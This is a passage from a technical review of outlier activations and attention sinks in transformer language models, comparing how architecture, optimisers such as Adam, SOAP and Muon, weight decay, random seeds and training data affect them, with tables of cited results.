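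The difference was larger when they extended models to texts beyond their training length. They trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one gated and one ordinary, to handle 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two scored almost the same on RULER, a benchmark for long texts (79.8 for the gated model and 79.5 for the ordinary one). They then used a method called YaRN to stretch the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens without further training. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

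Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks to balance its attention, and that changing the position encoding disturbs this balance. A gate doesn't depend on the encoding in the same way. The models scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens, which indicates that sinks did little harm within their training length. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because the gated model differs from the ordinary one in more than its lack of sinks.

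### Learned sinks

A designer can also keep the sink but move it out of the text, as in GPT-OSS. Each head's learned sink is a score $b$ that takes part in softmax but has no value vector, so the output becomes

$$o_i=\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^b}\,\bar v_i=\sigma(\ln Z_i-b)\,\bar v_i$$

where $Z_i$ and $\bar v_i$ now cover all the real tokens. The softmax-1 function that Kaul and colleagues used is the special case $b=0$. The learned score is a constant, yet the resulting gate still depends on the input because $Z_i$ does. This explains why a constant sink score can succeed where a constant gate fails.

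In the small models trained for *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, adding a learned sink score reduced the first token's share of attention to 0.5%. The relative size of that token's value vector recovered to 0.99, close to that of other tokens. First-token value vectors therefore seem to be small because the token serves as a sink, and not simply because it comes first. In gpt-oss-20b, between 34% and 48% of attention goes to the learned sink, so surplus attention evidently still goes to a sink even when no token in the text has to serve as one.

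### Linear attention and released models

Linear attention removes softmax altogether. In its basic form, it stores earlier tokens in a matrix $S$ and reads from it with the current query:

$$S_i=S_{i-1}+v_i\,k_i^\top,\qquad o_i=S_i\,q_i$$

The contributions of different tokens don't have to sum to 1, so a head can return almost nothing when its query matches no stored key. Gated DeltaNet, the version used in Alibaba's recent models, can also erase an old entry before writing a new one.

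Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in their 2-billion-parameter models:

| Attention | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Softmax with output gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear | 510 | 1.933 |
| Hybrid, one softmax layer in four | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Hybrid with output gate | 1,100 | 1.921 |

The peak fell by more than 90% with linear attention and rose again when a quarter of the layers used softmax. With the gate, the peak was higher in this model (2,800) than in Sun and colleagues' (202), probably because of persistent outlier channels, which gating does not remove. The two groups also used different learning rates, 0.0043 and 0.0003.

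Developers have adopted several of these changes, including the output gate in Qwen3-Next and the learned sinks in GPT-OSS. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every standard attention layer in the four sizes that *dQwen3.5* (2026) lists, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes the same ratio and reports that a hybrid outperformed a full-attention model on eight of nine selected benchmarks. It cautions that this comparison does not show which component produced each improvement. Adoption is evidence that the designs are practical at scale, but it provides little evidence about why outliers arise.

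### Whether softmax is the root cause

An and colleagues conclude from their experiments that softmax is the root cause of systematic outliers. They argue that some tokens need almost no update from attention. Because the attention weights must sum to 1, a head can make a small update only by directing most of its attention to tokens with small value vectors. This requires large differences between attention scores. Normalisation limits the inputs a head uses to compute those scores, so earlier feed-forward blocks compensate by writing very large values into the residual stream. Large gradients then produce weight outliers.

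The first half of the argument has strong support. Explicit scaling, gates that depend on the hidden vector, learned sinks, sigmoid attention and linear attention all give an attention head another way to make a small update, and each greatly reduced or eliminated massive activations in at least some models.

The second half is qualitative and does not explain the size of the outliers. The required gap between scores is only about 10 in a text of 2,048 tokens, and it grows with the logarithm of the text's length. Raising the residual values also has less and less effect on their normalised values, which have an upper limit. In the earlier example, where all other channels equal 1, raising the outlier from 80 to 1,000 increases its normalised value only from 50 to 64. The same increase shrinks the other channels about tenfold, so the main benefit of such extreme values may be a more constant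 key and a smaller value vector rather than a larger score.

The claim about gradients also needs correcting. An and colleagues argue that softmax produces steep gradients for the keys that dominate attention. The sensitivity of the sink's attention share to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial A_s}{\partial z_s}=A_s(1-A_s)$$

This peaks at 0.25 when the sink receives half of the attention and falls to about 0.05 when it receives 95%. Gradients through the scores therefore weaken as a sink becomes dominant. The value vector offers a better route, because it collects gradients from every later token in proportion to the attention each one gives it:

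$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_s}=\sum_i A_{i,s}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

Chen and Yao attribute massive activations partly to this concentration. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* adds that an output gate weakens each term of the sum even if the attention weights stay the same. This would help explain how a gate can reduce massive activations in a model that still has attention sinks.

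An and colleagues also suggest that outliers emerge mainly in deeper layers, where attention becomes more selective. This fits poorly with their own measurements, in which the first massive activations of LLaMA2-7B appear in the second of 32 layers. Training could still lead that early layer to produce outliers that later layers use, since gradients pass back through the whole model, but their derivation does not show this.

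Evidence from normalisation is a stronger argument against a single root cause. With sandwich normalisation or Dynamic Tanh, models kept ordinary softmax and strong attention sinks, but their largest activations fell by at least 86%. Softmax therefore makes sinks useful, and pre-norm allows models to produce them through massive activations, which are only one way to do so. In most of these experiments, changing either softmax or the normalisation was enough to suppress the extreme activations.

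The softmax explanation does not fit persistent outlier channels, because they remain under linear attention, output gates and learned sinks. An and colleagues' experiments could easily have missed these channels, because their criterion selects only far more extreme values. Their finding that changing attention eliminates "systematic outliers" therefore applies to massive activations and the linked attention and weight outliers, but not to channels that are moderately large at every token.

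## Optimiser, weight decay and random seed

Persistent outlier channels remain when researchers replace softmax attention, and they also appear in models without learned gains. The main alternative to an architectural explanation is that the optimiser, the algorithm that updates a model's weights during training, causes them. This argument starts from the observation that outliers line up with single channels, even though almost nothing in a transformer's design distinguishes one direction of the residual stream from another.

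### Why outliers should not line up with channels

A rotation replaces each channel with a weighted mix of all the channels, while keeping the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix. Suppose that we replace every hidden vector $h$ with $Rh$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the residual stream with $WR^\top$, and every matrix that writes to it with $RW$. Each block then computes the same thing as before, because

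$$(WR^\top)(Rh)=Wh$$

If all channels share one gain, RMSNorm works the same way after the rotation, since $h$ and $Rh$ have the same length. The original and rotated models then make identical predictions. In a model with 4,096 channels, a random rotation would spread a single value of 1,000 across all of them, with a typical magnitude of about 16 per channel. There is no obvious reason why training would favour the version with one extreme channel.

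Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, turned this argument into a test. If a hidden vector points in a random direction, its entries look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. They trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels, and found values above 6 in 20 to 60 channels of a typical layer. Kurtosis was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same hidden vectors. Kurtosis therefore measures whether large values line up with channels, regardless of how long the hidden vectors are.

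Elhage and colleagues then tested two possible causes of the outliers. The first was LayerNorm, which has a separate gain for each channel. When they replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain, the outliers became, if anything, more extreme. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might favour keeping large and small values in separate channels. They rotated the weights of a trained model, and its loss changed by much less than it does between random seeds.

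Elhage and colleagues also inserted fixed rotations during training. In one model, the same rotation separated the residual stream from every block. Kurtosis in the stream was 3, but the outliers reappeared in the vectors that the blocks read after rotating them back. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original. The outliers follow the coordinates in which the blocks store their weights, and they become large only when the blocks share those coordinates. This is evidence that the optimiser causes the outliers, though Elhage and colleagues did not call it conclusive.

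### Adam's separate step for every weight

The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the weights in proportion to the gradient $g$. Adam, which most language models use in some form, keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and makes the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ gives every weight its own step size.

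This makes the update depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. On the first step, $m/\sqrt v$ is 1 for both, so Adam moves them equally far. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes 7.14 and 7.00, and Adam again takes two equal steps. In the original coordinates, these steps move the first weight by 1.41 and leave the second unchanged. SGD would take the same step in either case.

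The example shows that Adam treats channels as special, but not why it makes a few of them so large. He et al. expanded the change in kurtosis in powers of the learning rate and found that the increase comes mainly from terms beyond the leading one. This fits their observation that lower learning rates produce smaller outliers.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compared Adam with SGD, which Elhage and colleagues had not done. They trained a 12-million-parameter model with each optimiser on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD, even after the SGD model reached the same loss. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach that loss, so the test is practical only for very small models.

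### OrthoAdam, Shampoo and SOAP

In 2024, two groups looked for optimisers that keep Adam's speed without favouring single channels. Kaul and colleagues proposed OrthoAdam, which requires no change to the model itself. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's running averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and then rotates the step back with $Q^\top$.

They compared optimisers in GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, training the SGD models eight times as long as the others:

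| Optimiser | Gains | Attention | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | shared | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | shared | softmax-1 | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | shared | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 18 | 25.3 |
| SGD | shared | softmax-1 | 3.2 | 13 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 44 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | shared | softmax | 323.0 | 726 | 27.3 |
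| OrthoAdam | per channel (RMSNorm) | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 737 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | per channel (LayerNorm) | softmax-1 | 188.4 | 515 | 26.6 |

RMSProp divides by $\sqrt v$, as Adam does, but keeps no running average of the gradient. The first five rows support the optimiser explanation, because outliers appear with Adam and RMSProp and almost vanish with SGD and OrthoAdam.

The last three rows show a limit to this. The outliers returned despite OrthoAdam when the model had per-channel gains, which tie a learned parameter to each channel. Apparently either Adam or per-channel gains can break the symmetry between channels, so removing only one of them may achieve little.

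The result with ordinary softmax partly reflects massive activations at the first token. In a longer run of the same GPT-2 design, OrthoAdam alone cut kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token, so it acted mainly on persistent channels. In a LLaMA-2 model of the same size, however, OrthoAdam alone left kurtosis at later tokens almost unchanged (169.5, compared with 170.0), and only the combination with softmax-1 reduced it, to 6.9. The symmetry argument does not predict this, because the model had shared gains. Something besides ordinary Adam must still have favoured single channels, and Kaul and colleagues do not identify it.

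The combination also worked at 1.4 billion parameters, where it lowered the first token's average peak from 56,798 to 182 without raising perplexity. Spreading a value of 56,798 evenly over 2,000 channels, with the vector's norm unchanged, would leave about 1,270 in each. This is well above 182, so the combination shrank the large values as well as spreading them out.

He and colleagues tested optimisers that choose their rotation from the gradients. Shampoo, an older method, tracks how the gradients of a weight matrix vary together and adjusts its steps along the main directions of variation. SOAP rotates the weights into those directions, applies AdamW and rotates the result back. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. He and colleagues compared AdamW with SOAP, and AdaFactor (a relative of Adam) with a Shampoo-like version of AdaFactor, in pre-norm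 models with 130 million parameters. Both rotated versions greatly reduced the outliers.

The optimiser also affected how much compression degraded the model. In a pre-norm OPT model with 125 million parameters, trained at a learning rate of 0.001, He and colleagues found that storing weights and activations in eight bits raised perplexity from 15.40 to 59.0 with AdamW, but only from 14.80 to 16.43 with SOAP.

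Increasing Adam's constant $\epsilon$ is a simpler way to make step sizes more equal. In a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues raised it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, and peak kurtosis fell from over 600 to below 10. At that scale, the change also made the model learn much more slowly.

### Muon and a trillion tokens

Shampoo reduced training speed to 75.5% of Adam's in measurements by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Muon, a newer optimiser, ran at 97.9%. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole and makes all its nonzero singular values equal:

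$$G=U\Sigma V^\top\;\mapsto\;UV^\top$$

Rotating the gradient simply rotates the update, since $RG=(RU)\Sigma V^\top$ becomes $R\,(UV^\top)$. Muon therefore has no preferred channels.

Park and colleagues also gave each RMSNorm a single gain and placed a learned matrix after the embedding layer and another before the output layer. They still trained the embedding and output layers with Adam, mainly for speed. The added matrices spread any outliers that arise in those layers over many channels. The table compares models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens. The last column gives perplexity with weights, activations and the stored keys and values in four bits.

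| Recipe | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | about 80,000 |
| Muon | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |
| Muon, for the embeddings too | 361.35 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Muon and one of the two architectural changes | 703.23 or 66.69 | 12.3 or 11.2 | 114.6 or 44.2 |
| Muon and both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 |

Changing only the optimiser lowered excess kurtosis by just 13%. Like the OrthoAdam results, this suggests that a neutral optimiser prevents outliers only if nothing else favours single channels. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers result from training strategies, but two of their three changes were to the architecture.

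They then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and it stayed free of outliers. Quantised to four bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. It still had attention sinks, which adds to the evidence that sinks do not require massive activations.

Muon may not make models easier to compress in every setting. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) found no consistent gain over AdamW when the weights were already rounded to very few bits during training, though it did not measure outliers in that experiment. Speed is also a weaker reason to switch to Muon for larger models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), the speed-up of Muon and similar optimisers over AdamW fell from 1.4 times at 100 million parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

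### Training settings and the outliers of OPT

Optimiser settings may explain why models of similar size and design differ. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) noted that large OPT models lose much of their accuracy in eight bits, while BLOOM, a model of similar size, loses little. They then trained one 6-billion-parameter design repeatedly, changing a few settings at a time. The table shows how storing weights and activations in eight bits changed average task scores.

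| Setting | Values | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, without gradient clipping | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | −0.09%, −0.26%, −1.36% |
| Gradient clipping, at weight decay 0.001 | on, off | +0.41%, −1.36% |
| Dropout | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | +0.32%, +0.31%, −0.27%, −0.57% |
| Number format, at weight decay 0.1 | bf16, fp16 | +0.32%, −0.76% |
| Number format, at weight decay 0.01 | bf16, fp16 | +0.77%, −1.73% |

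Gradient clipping shrinks unusually large gradients, and dropout sets random activations to zero during training. The bf16 and fp16 number formats both use 16 bits, but bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes. Meta trained OPT in fp16, whereas BLOOM's developers used bf16. This difference fits the experimental result.

Using the best settings, Ahmadian and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model that lost no accuracy when compressed on three tasks where OPT-66B had dropped by 42%. Its design is very similar to OPT's, so a pre-norm transformer of this size is not necessarily hard to compress. The settings they tested moved scores by only about two percentage points, so they are unlikely to explain the 42% drop on their own. The two models' training text also differed.

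The link to outliers is also indirect. Dettmers and colleagues' cut-off of 6.0 was too high for these models. Ahmadian and colleagues tried adapted versions, but the number of outlier channels did not clearly correlate with the loss of accuracy. Their results on dropout also conflict with those of He and colleagues, who found that removing dropout from a pre-norm OPT model raised its kurtosis from 25.6 to 46.7.

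Ahmadian and colleagues found that every LayerNorm gain in the 6-billion-parameter OPT model is exactly 1.0. Unequal gains therefore cannot explain the model's outliers, which leaves Adam as a plausible source of their alignment with channels.

### Learning rate and weight decay at 7 billion parameters

Sun and colleagues (2026) measured massive activations directly while changing one setting at a time in their 7-billion-parameter model. They trained the baseline on 100 billion tokens with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, weight decay of 0.1 and an AdamW $\beta_2$ of 0.95.

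| Change | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Learning rate 0.000075 | 1,447 | 18.6% | 11.8 |
| Learning rate 0.00015 | 2,251 | 31.8% | 10.7 |
| Learning rate 0.0006 | 3,773 | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| Learning rate 0.0012 | 2,723 | 39.2% | 10.2 |
| Learning rate never lowered | 2,870 | 56.8% | 10.7 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
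| $\beta_2$ of 0.9 | 2,832 | 49.0% | 10.1 |
| $\beta_2$ of 0.999 | 1,855 | 20.9% | 10.7 |
| 200 billion tokens | 1,848 | 63.3% | 9.5 |

Removing weight decay more than tripled the largest activation, but it also weakened the sinks and raised perplexity slightly. The largest activation grew as the learning rate rose to 0.0003, then shrank at 0.0012. $\beta_2$ sets how many steps Adam averages squared gradients over, roughly 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999. Both values gave a smaller largest activation than the baseline.

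None of these changes removed the massive activations, whereas changing the normalisation lowered the peak to 520 or less. AdamW's settings therefore affect the size of the outliers but not whether they appear. The experiments cannot show what a different optimiser would do.

### Growth over training and the gradient bound

The smaller peak after 200 billion tokens suggests that massive activations do not simply keep growing. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted their growth in the Pythia suite with one formula for the max-to-median ratio at training step $t$:

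$$r(t)=A\,e^{-\kappa x}\ln x+K,\qquad x=\tau t+t_0$$

Across 188 layers, the fit explained 98.4% of the variation on average, and the five constants were partly predictable from a model's architecture. For positive $A$, the ratio peaks where $x\ln x=1/\kappa$, which may be after training ends. A five-constant formula can fit many smooth curves, so the close fit doesn't show what drives the growth.

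Chen and Yao describe how gradients collect at an attention sink, which gives a reason for large values to arise. At the first token, these gradients arrive mainly through the value vector and partly through the key. The query receives none because the first token's attention to itself is always 1.

The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm. If $g_y$ is the gradient at the output of the normalisation and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of gains $\gamma$, the gradient at the input is

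$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)\Gamma\,g_y$$

The matrix in brackets removes the part of the gradient that points along $x$, so it cannot make the gradient longer. This gives the bound

$$\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert\le\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|\;\lVert g_y\rVert}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

The gradient stays below a level $\tau$ if $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ reaches $\max_j|\gamma_j|\,\lVert g_y\rVert/\tau$, so a token that receives ten times as much gradient needs to be ten times as large. McClendon and colleagues report that Chen and Yao tested the idea by weakening gradients on the value path, which suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

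The bound depends on the size of the whole vector, so it doesn't explain why that size would be concentrated in one channel. It also sets only a minimum. A vector ten times larger than necessary would still satisfy it, so something else must stop the growth.

### Weight decay sets the peak

McClendon and colleagues argue that weight decay stops it. Let $w$ be the weights that write to a massive channel, $\tilde g$ Adam's rescaled gradient for them and $\lambda$ the weight-decay coefficient. The weights grow as long as

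$$-\frac{\langle w,\tilde g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}>\lambda$$

The left side is the rate at which training pushes the weights to grow, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410M, where $\lambda$ is 0.01, the raw gradients give a growth rate of about 0.0001. Adam divides the gradients by $\sqrt v$, which is tiny for weights with small gradients. This raises the growth rate above 0.01 for large channels but leaves it near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam's rescaling therefore sustains the large channels against decay, which may help explain why SGD does not produce them.

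McClendon and colleagues varied the weight decay $\lambda$ in their own models and found that the peak magnitude of the massive activation scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Ten times as much decay lowers the peak by a factor of about 3.2 and makes it occur earlier in training. Without decay, the activation had not peaked by the end of the run.

The exponent fits their balance equation if the push towards growth is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the activation's magnitude. At the peak, this push equals the pull of decay, which is proportional to $\lambda m$, so $m^2$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$. They inferred the $1/m$ rule from the measured exponent, so the exponent does not count as a successful prediction. A separate measurement supports the rule. Before the peak, $\lVert w\rVert$ increased with the square root of time, as it should if its growth rate is proportional to $1/\lVert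 w\rVert$.

There is a less specific explanation for both patterns. Suppose that AdamW's steps have a constant length $s$ and are mostly perpendicular to $w$. Each step then adds $\eta^2s^2$ to $\lVert w\rVert^2$ and decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, so they balance at

$$\lVert w\rVert=s\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{2\lambda}}$$

This also gives square-root growth and a peak proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$ for any weights of this kind. The scaling is therefore good evidence that weight decay limits the outliers, but not that there is a scaling law specific to outliers.

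Weight decay explains the later decline less well. In one model with $\lambda=0.1$, the length of $w$ grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. The activation therefore shrank by about a fifth even though $w$ grew, and McClendon and colleagues do not establish why.

Weight decay limits outliers but may also help create them. *Scaling FP8 training to trillion-token LLMs* links the growth of SwiGLU outliers late in training to a related penalty on large weights, which aligns the gate and up-projection rows of a unit. Parallel rows amplify one input direction with the smallest possible weights, so the penalty favours them.

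### Random seeds and the choice of channel

McClendon and colleagues also compared models that share an architecture and a dataset but start from different random seeds:

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels at the sink token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410M | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410M | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
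| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia models have no channel in common, as expected by chance. Three random draws of three channels from 1,024 have no overlap about 97% of the time. Channel 399 appears in both of the smaller models, which would happen by chance in about 2% of such pairs. This single overlap is weak evidence that some channels are more likely to become outliers.

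All of these models developed outliers, so architecture and data together are enough to produce them but do not determine which channels carry them. The seed also affected how many channels carried the sink (between one and three), the layer where they arose and the position of the sink token. A seed usually controls both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so the comparison does not show which of the two determines the channels. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2 scale transformers* traces one unusual channel to a small variation in the starting weights, which is evidence for the starting weights.

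Which channels become the largest is settled early in training. In Pythia-410M, the final top three channels held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 until training ended at step 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel was first 221, then 308, then 207, which stayed the largest from about step 5,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length in Pythia-410M grew from 55% to 99%, mostly because other channels shrank.

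The three surviving channels are partly redundant. At step 16,000, removing any one of them lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowered it by 0.08. It is unclear why some large channels survive and others collapse, since Adam's rescaled gradients push both groups to grow at similar rates.

### Optimiser against architecture

He and colleagues' OPT experiments allow a direct comparison, because they changed the optimiser and the architecture separately. These models have 125 million parameters and trained at a learning rate of 0.001. The figures are kurtosis averaged over layers, which cannot fall below 1:

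| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Outlier Protected block | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Changing either the pre-norm layers or the optimiser removes most of the outliers, and changing both removes nearly all of them. He et al. infer that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and optimisers that give each weight its own step size. This interaction explains the table better than either cause alone.

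At larger scales, the evidence for an architectural cause is stronger. Sandwich normalisation and Dynamic Tanh cut the largest activations by at least 86% in 7-billion-parameter models that still used AdamW. No comparable experiment shows that changing the optimiser alone does this. OrthoAdam needed shared gains and softmax-1, and Muon had little effect at 1.4 billion parameters until Park and colleagues also changed the architecture. SOAP worked in ordinary pre-norm models, but He and colleagues tested it in those models only at 125 to 130 million parameters.

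Architectural studies mostly report the largest activation, whereas optimiser studies mostly report kurtosis, which a rotation alone can reduce to 3. A model could therefore have low kurtosis while its first token still had an enormous hidden vector, spread over all channels. Kaul and colleagues' largest model shows that activations can actually shrink, but they had also changed its attention. To separate the optimiser's effect from that of the attention change, researchers would need to train a standard pre-norm model of several billion parameters with SOAP or Muon and report the length and kurtosis of each token's hidden vector.

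## What training data does and does not change

Most experiments on optimisers, seeds and normalisation keep the training text fixed, so they cannot show whether the text matters. It could affect whether outliers appear, which tokens trigger them, or what the outlier channels encode. If the training text causes outliers, some change to the text alone should make them disappear. If it determines which tokens trigger them, changing where certain tokens occur in the text should move the outliers to other tokens. If it determines what a channel encodes, the channel's value should follow some property of the text, such as how common a word is.

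Unlike training text, input to a finished model doesn't change its weights, so it can only test how that model responds.

### Models trained on different corpora

An and colleagues found outliers in Phi-2, OPT-6.7B and several LLaMA models. Microsoft trained Phi-2 on a mixture that included a large share of text written by other language models, while Meta trained OPT and LLaMA mainly on web pages and other human writing. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because all these models have a pre-norm layout and an Adam-type optimiser, which could produce outliers regardless of the text, and Phi-2's mixture also includes filtered web pages.

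Experiments on small models cover a wider range of training text. He and colleagues found outliers in models trained only on code, and Caples and Neuhaus found them in a model trained only on synthetic children's stories. The same stories produced no outliers when SGD replaced Adam, so that text alone is not enough to cause them.

None of these studies changes the corpus while keeping the architecture, optimiser and seed fixed. He and colleagues come closest, with pre-norm models of 1.2 billion parameters trained on books and on educational web text at the same peak learning rate. Both had far higher kurtosis than the matching Outlier Protected models, but the web-text model saw about 21 times as many tokens. A clean test would also need to keep the tokeniser fixed, since a new one changes which tokens exist.

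### Networks that never see language

Image networks are a more radical change of data. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, trained five image transformers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and recorded the largest activation in each:

| Network | Parameters | Largest activation during training | Largest activation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 28 million | 1,556 | 534 |
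| Swin-S | 50 million | 6,402 | 1,758 |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 4,824 | 876 |
| ViT-S | 22 million | 328 | 174 |
| ViT-B | 87 million | 1,579 | 106 |

A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Swin is a variant in which patches attend only to others in the same window. The peaks in the Swin networks are similar to those in many language models. Liang and colleagues argue that very frequent special tokens cannot be the root cause of outliers, because image patches have no equivalent of them. This is a good argument against any explanation that depends on words, although photographs also have repetitive content, such as blank sky.

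*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in networks without attention. One is a small fully connected network with residual connections, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Another is ResNet18, a convolutional network for images, from which the researchers removed the usual normalisation. The largest activations in this ResNet18 reached about 15,000, compared with about 2,000 in a small ViT and 6,000 in a GPT trained on Shakespeare. Large activations can therefore arise without softmax attention or normalisation in at least some kinds of network.

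These results need some care because the study tracks the sum of the three largest activations, which also grows when the whole hidden state grows, and nothing in an unnormalised ResNet18 limits its overall scale. The study also uses "massive activation" broadly. In its GPT, and in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 models it examines, the large values occur at every token, which makes them closer to persistent outlier channels.

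In a digit-recognition network without residual connections, large values still arose in the first layer but faded in later layers. The study trained all its networks with Adam, so its results cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of training in general.

One paper reports transformers without outliers on non-language data. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) looked for outliers in a Vision Transformer, a protein model (ESM) and an audio model (Wav2Vec). In the Vision Transformer, disabling two outlier channels lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 92.5% to 84.9%, while disabling two random channels had almost no effect. They found no outliers in the protein and audio models, and suggested that this might be because those models have only 30 to 40 distinct tokens, compared with tens of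 thousands in a language model.

This is the most direct hint, though a weak one, that data could determine whether outliers appear. Puccetti and colleagues define an outlier by its unusual normalisation parameters and by the damage done by removing it, so they could have missed extreme activations. The protein and audio models also differ from language models in more than their vocabulary. The Shakespeare GPT may be a counterexample. It predicts the next token correctly 63% of the time, which suggests that its tokens are single characters. If so, it has outliers despite a vocabulary of only about 65.

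### The claim that outliers are independent of data

Liang and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers are "data-independent". They base this on a test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they call the Contradiction Stethoscope:

| Weights | Input | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| trained | real text | above 1,000 in most layers |
| random | real text | below 10 |
| trained | Gaussian noise | extreme outliers remain |

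Feeding a model noise tests whether outliers depend on special tokens in the input, because noise should remove any that do. The test shows convincingly that the extreme values come from the trained weights and do not need meaningful input. Mao and colleagues reached the same conclusion using random sequences of real tokens.

The trained weights depend on the training text, but all the runs with trained weights use the same model, so the test varies the input and not the training data. A model trained on a very different corpus might have no outliers, and the result in the table would be the same. The result supports describing the outliers as independent of the input, but not as independent of data in general.

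Liang and colleagues add an account of how the weights produce an outlier. They treat a two-layer feed-forward block as two matrices, temporarily ignoring the activation function. Let $A$ be the up-projection, with singular values $s_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, and let $w$ be the row of the down-projection that writes to channel $k$. The output in that channel is

$$y_k=w^\top A\,x=\sum_i s_i\,(w^\top u_i)(v_i^\top x)$$

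A term is large when $w$ lines up with $u_i$ and the input $x$ lines up with $v_i$. They checked this in a ViT-B model, in the first layer with an extreme value. The leading term alone gives

$$18.189\times(-9.1847)\times(-5.6165)\approx 938$$

Including the activation function brings the estimate to 884, close to the true value of 880, so the formula explains this outlier very well. But it is not evidence that the outlier is independent of data, because one of the formula's three factors is the match between the weights and the input, and the formula does not explain why training aligned the weights.

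Their experiments on removing outliers say more about training data. They added a penalty to the training objective that depends on the size of the activations $a$ at the output of each layer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}\!\left[\left(\frac{|a|}{\tau}\right)^{4}\right]$$

With $\tau=3$, the penalty on an activation of 30 is 10,000 times the penalty on an activation of 3. In a GPT-2 model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on web text, the penalty lowered the peak activation from 32,889 to 19, and perplexity fell from 13.84 to 12.39. In the five image networks, the penalty kept the peak between 22 and 38 throughout training and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

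A network can fit the same text and photographs equally well without outliers, so the data do not require them. (The large drop in GPT-2's perplexity may mean that the baseline trained poorly.) The data could still make outliers more likely when training does not penalize them.

### How much the input text matters

Before quantising a model, engineers often run a small sample of text, called a calibration set, through it to find which activations are large. If outliers depended strongly on the input, the choice of sample would matter a great deal.

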